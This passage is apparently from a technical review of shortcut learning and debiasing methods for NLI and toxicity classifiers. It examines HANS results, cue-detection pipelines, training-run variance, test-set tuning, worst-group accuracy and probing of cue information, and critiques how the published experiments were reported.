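| BERT, PoE | 54.3% | 15.3% | 29.0% | 94.8% | 63.8% |
| BERT, JTT | 34.2% | 25.5% | 34.0% | 85.2% | 58.2% |
| RoBERTa, plain | 80.5% | 30.2% | 40.7% | 98.5% | 74.5% |
| RoBERTa, PoE | 88.4% | 36.4% | 52.0% | 97.1% | 78.0% |

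PoE raised BERT's average accuracy on non-entailed pairs by 27 points and JTT raised it by 26, but accuracy on entailed pairs fell by 5 points with PoE and 14 with JTT. Ravuru and Srivastava write that accuracy on entailed pairs stayed above 97 percent for every method except one, but by their other figures, both PoE and JTT fell below 97 percent on BERT.

The normal model from the example gives a rough estimate of how well each classifier separates the two kinds of pair. The distance between the averages, which was 1 standard deviation in the example, is about 0.9 for plain BERT, 1.2 for BERT with PoE and 0.6 for BERT with JTT. It is about 2.2 for plain RoBERTa and 2.1 for RoBERTa with PoE. By this estimate, PoE made BERT somewhat better at separating the pairs, while JTT's gain came entirely from the lean. The estimate is fragile because it pools three different subsets and because a small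 error in an accuracy near 100 percent changes it a lot. Researchers could check it directly with little extra work by reporting AUROC, which a uniform lean doesn't affect, or by shifting plain BERT's cut-off between the two answers and scoring it again.

### Finding the cues and editing them out

Ravuru and Srivastava built a pipeline, UNMASK, that proposes cues automatically and then tests whether a trained model uses them. For MNLI, it works as follows:

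1. GPT-4o reads 5,000 training pairs without their labels, in batches of 40, and proposes up to five surface patterns per batch. It writes each pattern as a line of Python that is true or false for any pair.
2. A second model, Qwen3-32B, checks these expressions, and GPT-4o corrects the faulty ones. Removing duplicates reduces 625 patterns to 172.
3. A statistical test keeps the patterns that go with a particular label in one part of the data and again in a held-out part. The pipeline selects ten of these.
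4. GPT-4o rewrites pairs to remove a pattern without changing the right label. The Python expression confirms the removal, and Qwen3-32B labels the new pair without seeing the intended label.
5. The classifier labels both versions. A cue counts as used if removing it lowers the probability of the associated label by more than 3 points on average and the drop is statistically significant.

In all three training runs, BERT used nine of the ten cues and RoBERTa used six. The table shows five of the cues. The odds ratio compares the odds of the label with and without the cue.

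| Cue | Label | Odds ratio | Average change in probability | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over half the words shared | entailment | 3.2 | −13.2 points | both |
| Negation word in the hypothesis | contradiction | 2.9 | −7.9 points | both |
| Hypothesis more than 1.5 times as long as the premise | neutral | 3.3 | −11.1 points | both |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | contradiction | 5.4 | −6.8 points | BERT |
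| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | contradiction | 10.0 | −7.4 points | neither |

The last cue has the highest odds ratio of the ten, and Ravuru and Srivastava cite it as proof that a strong correlation in the data doesn't guarantee that a model uses it. That is true in general, but this cue is poor evidence for it. Its average drop of 7.4 points was larger than the drop for some cues that passed the test. It failed because only 27 edited pairs were available, too few to make the drop significant. By the paper's own calculation, the test had about a one in three chance of detecting an effect of that size.

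An edit can also change more than the cue. A human reviewer checked 50 of the edited NLI pairs and, by a strict standard, found that five no longer had the right label. If one edit in ten changes the label, even a model that ignores the cue should lose up to 10 points on average, which is as large as many of the measured drops. The reviewer considered the five cases borderline (one kind of edit softened "never" to "rarely"), so the real loss from changed labels is probably smaller. Removing word overlap also makes a pair harder for readers who don't rely on the cue, because they need to know more synonyms.

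Some edits leave negation in the hypothesis. In the paper's worked example, the hypothesis denies that temples in Nepal may take the pagoda form "because no one knows this construction style". The edited version uses "cannot" and "unknown" instead. It counts as free of negation because the Python expression's list of negation words doesn't include "cannot". If BERT reacts to "cannot" as it does to "not", results on such edits will underestimate its reliance on negation.

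The pipeline confirmed no shortcuts in two sets of film reviews. It proposed words such as "terrible" and "superb", which correlate strongly with the label, but removing them changed BERT's probabilities by less than 1 point on average. Of the 13 cues with enough examples to test, none passed. Ravuru and Srivastava had expected this because such words express the sentiment itself.

### The ensemble compared with a better pre-trained model

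Ravuru and Srivastava trained BERT with PoE, giving a small bias-only model the cues that had passed the editing test. BERT's score on HANS rose from 52.4 ± 1.7 to 63.8 ± 4.1 percent over three runs, and its MNLI accuracy fell by 0.9 points. Plain RoBERTa scored 74.5 ± 1.4 percent on HANS, which is 22 points above plain BERT, compared with the 11 points BERT gained from PoE. Adding PoE to RoBERTa raised its score by only 3.5 points.

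The training settings exaggerate RoBERTa's advantage. With the batch size listed for BERT, five passes through MNLI's 392,000 pairs take about 1,900 updates. The learning rate was set to rise over the first 2,000, so it apparently never reached its full value. RoBERTa received about 4,400 updates and reached the full rate after 700. Since the exceptions to a cue take longer to learn, this difference probably held BERT back on HANS. Tu and colleagues found a gap of 11.6 points between the two plain models. That is about half the gap found here, but still about twice the 5.5 points that Clark and colleagues gained with PoE.

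It is also unclear how much of PoE's gain came from removing the overlap cue. In one comparison, the bias-only model received only the ten individual words most strongly associated with a label. It couldn't detect overlap between two sentences from these words, yet PoE with this model still reached 60.5 percent on HANS, a gain of 8 points, compared with 11 for the full set of cues. This result comes from a single run, so chance may have contributed. Discounting easy examples of any kind may also make BERT less likely to answer "entailment".

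The gain on HANS doesn't make the debiased model robust in general. ANLI is an NLI dataset that people wrote in three rounds to fool existing models. On these rounds, BERT with PoE scored 22.9, 28.4 and 29.9 percent, and RoBERTa with PoE scored 31.8, 27.4 and 29.8, all below the 33.3 percent expected from guessing. Scores can fall below chance because the writers looked for examples that models get wrong. SCER, a method that penalizes a cue's direction in the model's vectors, scored 4 points lower than PoE on HANS with BERT, but within 0.3 points of it on every round of ANLI.

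### Identical training, different models

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times. The runs differed only in the classifier's initial weights and the order of the training examples. All 100 models scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent on MNLI, but their accuracy on non-entailed lexical overlap pairs ranged from 5 to 55 percent, with a mean of 28 and a standard deviation of 12. The best of the 100 was right on 66 percent of pairs that swap subject and object, while the BERT model in the original HANS study got all such pairs wrong.

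The size of the test set can't explain this spread. Each subset has 5,000 pairs, so the sampling error for an accuracy of 28 percent is about 0.6 points. By contrast, *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes 1,000 runs of BERT-base on a small paraphrase dataset with an ordinary test set. The standard deviation between runs was 0.80 points on that test set, but the estimated standard deviation of real differences in accuracy was only 0.21 points. The rest of the variation depended on which examples happened to be in the test set. BERT-large was much less stable, with a real standard deviation of about 2.1 points.

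The 100 models may not vary around a single typical solution. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports a finding by Juneja and colleagues that the runs that did well on lexical overlap and those that failed lie in separate basins, which are regions of weights with low loss. Moving from one basin to another means passing through weights that fit the training data worse. If each run lands in one basin or the other partly by luck, an average over three runs depends heavily on how many landed in each. Ravuru and Srivastava's three PoE runs with BERT scored 37, 51 and 75 percent on this subset.

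Plain BERT's overall HANS score, averaged from the six subset means of the 100 runs, is about 57 percent. Its standard deviation should be about 2 points if the subsets vary independently, and 3 if they rise and fall together. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the 7.8-point gap between plain BERT's scores in Wang and colleagues' comparison (60.2) and Ravuru and Srivastava's (52.4). Differences in training settings probably contributed, because Wang and colleagues' batch size gives about 61,000 updates in five epochs, over 30 times as many as in Ravuru and Srivastava's training.

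A low baseline makes a gain look larger. PoE raised BERT's score twice as much in Ravuru and Srivastava's experiments as in Clark and colleagues', but Ravuru and Srivastava's debiased BERT scored 63.8, compared with 67.9 for Clark and colleagues' debiased BERT and 62.4 for their plain BERT. Wang and colleagues give standard deviations for READ but not for their plain BERT.

### Choosing settings on the test set

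The same variation makes it risky to choose settings by their challenge-set scores. Suppose a researcher tries ten settings that make no real difference and reports the best score. If scores are normally distributed, the best of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. PoE on BERT had a standard deviation of 4.1 points on HANS, so selection alone would add about 6 points. Clark and colleagues and Ghaddar and colleagues both tuned some settings by challenge-set scores. When Honda and colleagues chose settings using only ID data, most of the published gains shrank. Selection may have inflated the published gains, but poorly chosen settings could also explain the shrinkage.

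Test data can also influence the choice of settings in less obvious ways. In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov used ID accuracy to choose settings for new experiments, but reused settings known to work from earlier papers where these existed. If an earlier team had tuned on HANS, they reused settings chosen that way. Ravuru and Srivastava report their main results on CivilComments with nine cues for BERT and ten for RoBERTa. For the leading method, each was the better choice on the test set, but by only 1.2 points for BERT and 0.2 for RoBERTa.

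Choosing settings on ID data is safe but uninformative. The 100 BERT models differed by at most 1.2 points on MNLI, so it would have been hard to use MNLI accuracy to pick out the ones that did well on HANS. It is better to choose settings on a separate OOD development set, with different templates from the test set and preferably a different cue.

### The worst group and a reversed ranking

Worst-group accuracy is another measure of reliance on a cue. Researchers sort the test examples into groups by label and cue, compute the accuracy in each group and report the lowest. CivilComments has 16 groups, one for each combination of a label (toxic or not) and one of eight identities mentioned in the comments, such as Christian or Black. Plain BERT classifies 92.6 percent of all comments correctly, but only 59.0 percent in its worst group, toxic comments that mention Christians.

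Ravuru and Srivastava tested the same methods on both tasks. One method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), retrains only the last layer on data balanced by label and cue. A variant retrains the whole model on that data.

| Method | HANS, BERT | HANS, RoBERTa | Worst group on CivilComments, BERT | Worst group on CivilComments, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 52.4% | 74.5% | 59.0% | 55.7% |
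| PoE | 63.8% | 78.0% | 66.0% | 64.9% |
| PoE with extra weight on rare groups | 65.0% | 78.6% | 64.7% | 61.8% |
| SCER | 59.6% | 75.3% | 67.1% | 67.6% |
| DFR, whole model | 56.8% | 76.7% | 67.0% | 71.8% |
| DFR, last layer only | no gain | no gain | 71.8% | 72.1% |

A high rank on HANS is little guide to which method will work on another dataset. The two versions of PoE led on HANS but trailed on CivilComments, where retraining the last layer worked best. Plain RoBERTa scored 22 points higher than plain BERT on HANS but 3 points lower in the worst group on CivilComments. Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that the identity cues in CivilComments all favour one label, so a new last layer can correct for them, whereas the NLI cues involve three labels and patterns spread across both sentences.

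Worst-group accuracy can also rise without any overall improvement. PoE raised BERT's worst-group accuracy by 7 points, but the average over the 16 groups went from 77.7 to 77.6 percent because gains on some groups were offset by losses on others. PoE trained with the UNMASK cues was more accurate than PoE trained with simpler sets of cues on all eight groups of non-toxic comments, and less accurate on all eight groups of toxic ones. Ravuru and Srivastava interpret this as stronger suppression of the link between identity and toxicity, but a general tendency to predict "not toxic" would produce the same pattern.

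The worst group is also often small. When MNLI pairs were grouped by label and negation, the worst group was neutral pairs with a negation, which had 87 examples. Each example therefore changes the group's accuracy by more than 1 percentage point. Three methods tied for first place with RoBERTa because each got an average of 67 examples right.

### Better scores with more information about the cue

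Mendelson and Belinkov found that when a model does better on HANS because it has stopped using word overlap, its internal vectors contain more information about overlap rather than less. They trained a linear probe to predict from a model's CLS vector whether a premise and hypothesis had the cue, for example whether every word of the hypothesis appeared in the premise. Half of the probe's examples had the cue.

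Besides accuracy, they measured how quickly the probe learned. The labels arrive in blocks. The probe trains on the blocks it has already seen, then predicts the next, and each label costs −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the probe gave it. Guessing costs 1 bit per label, so

compression = number of labels / total bits

The table gives results for overlap on MNLI over five runs. "Focal loss" is the debiased focal loss of Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues. A compression of 3.2 means about 0.31 bits per label.

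| Model | Compression | Probe accuracy | HANS, non-entailed lexical overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT with random weights | 1.4 | 59.7% | – |
| BERT before fine-tuning | 1.9 | 77.4% | – |
| BERT, plain fine-tuning | 3.2 | 88.8% | 38.9% ± 18.8 |
| PoE with overlap features | 4.0 | 91.7% | 65.3% ± 4.8 |
| PoE with TinyBERT | 3.6 | 90.9% | 63.5% ± 5.5 |
| Focal loss with TinyBERT, trained together | 4.9 | 93.0% | 74.0% ± 5.8 |

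Fine-tuning made the cue easier to extract, and debiasing made it easier still. When Mendelson and Belinkov strengthened the debiasing by raising the exponent γ in the focal loss from 1 to 4, the cue became even easier to extract. The extractability of other linguistic information, such as tense or the number of the subject, hardly changed, so debiasing had not made everything in the vectors easier to extract. *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding* (2022) also reports an increase for every debiasing method it compares except its own, DCT. DCT made the cues hardest to extract, although several other methods score higher on HANS.

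Mendelson and Belinkov also report that methods with larger gains tended to make the cue more extractable. The correlation was positive in six of seven combinations of dataset and cue, ranging from 0.29 to 0.76. In the seventh, negation on MNLI, it was −0.26. Each correlation was computed from only six to eight models, and none is individually statistically significant. On SNLI, two methods improved on HANS while making overlap less extractable than plain fine-tuning did. The evidence that debiasing usually fails to remove the cue is therefore stronger than the evidence that better debiasing amplifies it.

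A model can encode more information about a cue without relying on it more. A model that handles overlapping pairs correctly may need to recognize them to check the word order. Singh's probes detected a speaker label almost perfectly in models that the label barely influenced. But a model that over-corrects must also detect the cue to predict against it, and a probe can't distinguish these cases. The extra information becomes a risk if somebody reuses the vectors for another task, because a new classifier could rely on the cue again.

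Deleting information about the cues can do more harm than good. Ravuru and Srivastava used LEACE to remove the directions of the verified cues from BERT's vectors. BERT lost about 15 points on MNLI, and its accuracy on entailed HANS pairs fell to around three quarters.

They also repeated the editing test, which measures use of the cue more directly than a probe does, on some of the debiased models. Retraining BERT's last layer reduced the effect of removing a cue by 62 percent, and PoE reduced it by 52 percent, with a standard deviation of 23 points between runs, but only PoE improved the HANS score. A model that becomes less confident about everything will also react less to an edit, so the test's results need to be read alongside accuracy.

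### What challenge sets can establish

Despite these problems, challenge sets can expose weaknesses that ordinary test sets miss. The 100 BERT models scored about the same on MNLI, and only HANS showed how differently they treated sentence structure, which is why McCoy and colleagues recommend OOD tests. HANS sentences are also simple, so a model that can't tell who visited whom has a real deficiency, even if it does well on other tests.

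A low score on a challenge set is stronger evidence than a high one. BERT's accuracy on non-entailed subsequence pairs was at most 14 percent across 100 runs, which rules out the claim that it had learned the relevant grammar from MNLI. A high score rules out only the heuristics that the set was built to catch, and a model can score well by predicting the other answer more often or by learning the set's templates.

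Testing the same examples with and without a misleading cue makes a gain easier to interpret. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, did this with Llama 3.1 8B and synthetic medical cases. Some cases included an early suggestion of a diagnosis. The suggestion was right in 70 percent of these cases in training and always wrong in the test. Plain fine-tuning gave 65.8 percent accuracy without the suggestion and 37.0 percent with it. Their method, which also trains on written statements of which evidence to trust and which to avoid, gave 68.2 and 45.2 percent. The clinical evidence is identical in both conditions, so the remaining 23-point gap measures the harm done by the suggestion. The scores without the suggestion show that the method didn't lower accuracy on ordinary cases.

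A sound report of a gain on HANS includes the accuracy on entailed and non-entailed pairs for each heuristic, along with the accuracy on MNLI. It compares the method with a plain model that the same team trained with the same code and number of updates, and with a stronger pre-trained model without debiasing. It also identifies the data the researchers used to choose the settings and includes at least one test of a different cue. An editing test on the debiased model helps to show whether the cue itself has lost influence.

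Researchers also need to run each method enough times to detect a difference between methods. When the standard deviation between runs is 4 points, as it is for PoE on BERT, they need about ten runs of each method to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points at the 5 percent significance level. To detect a difference of 2 points, about the size of READ's lead over the next method on HANS, they would need more than 60 runs of each.
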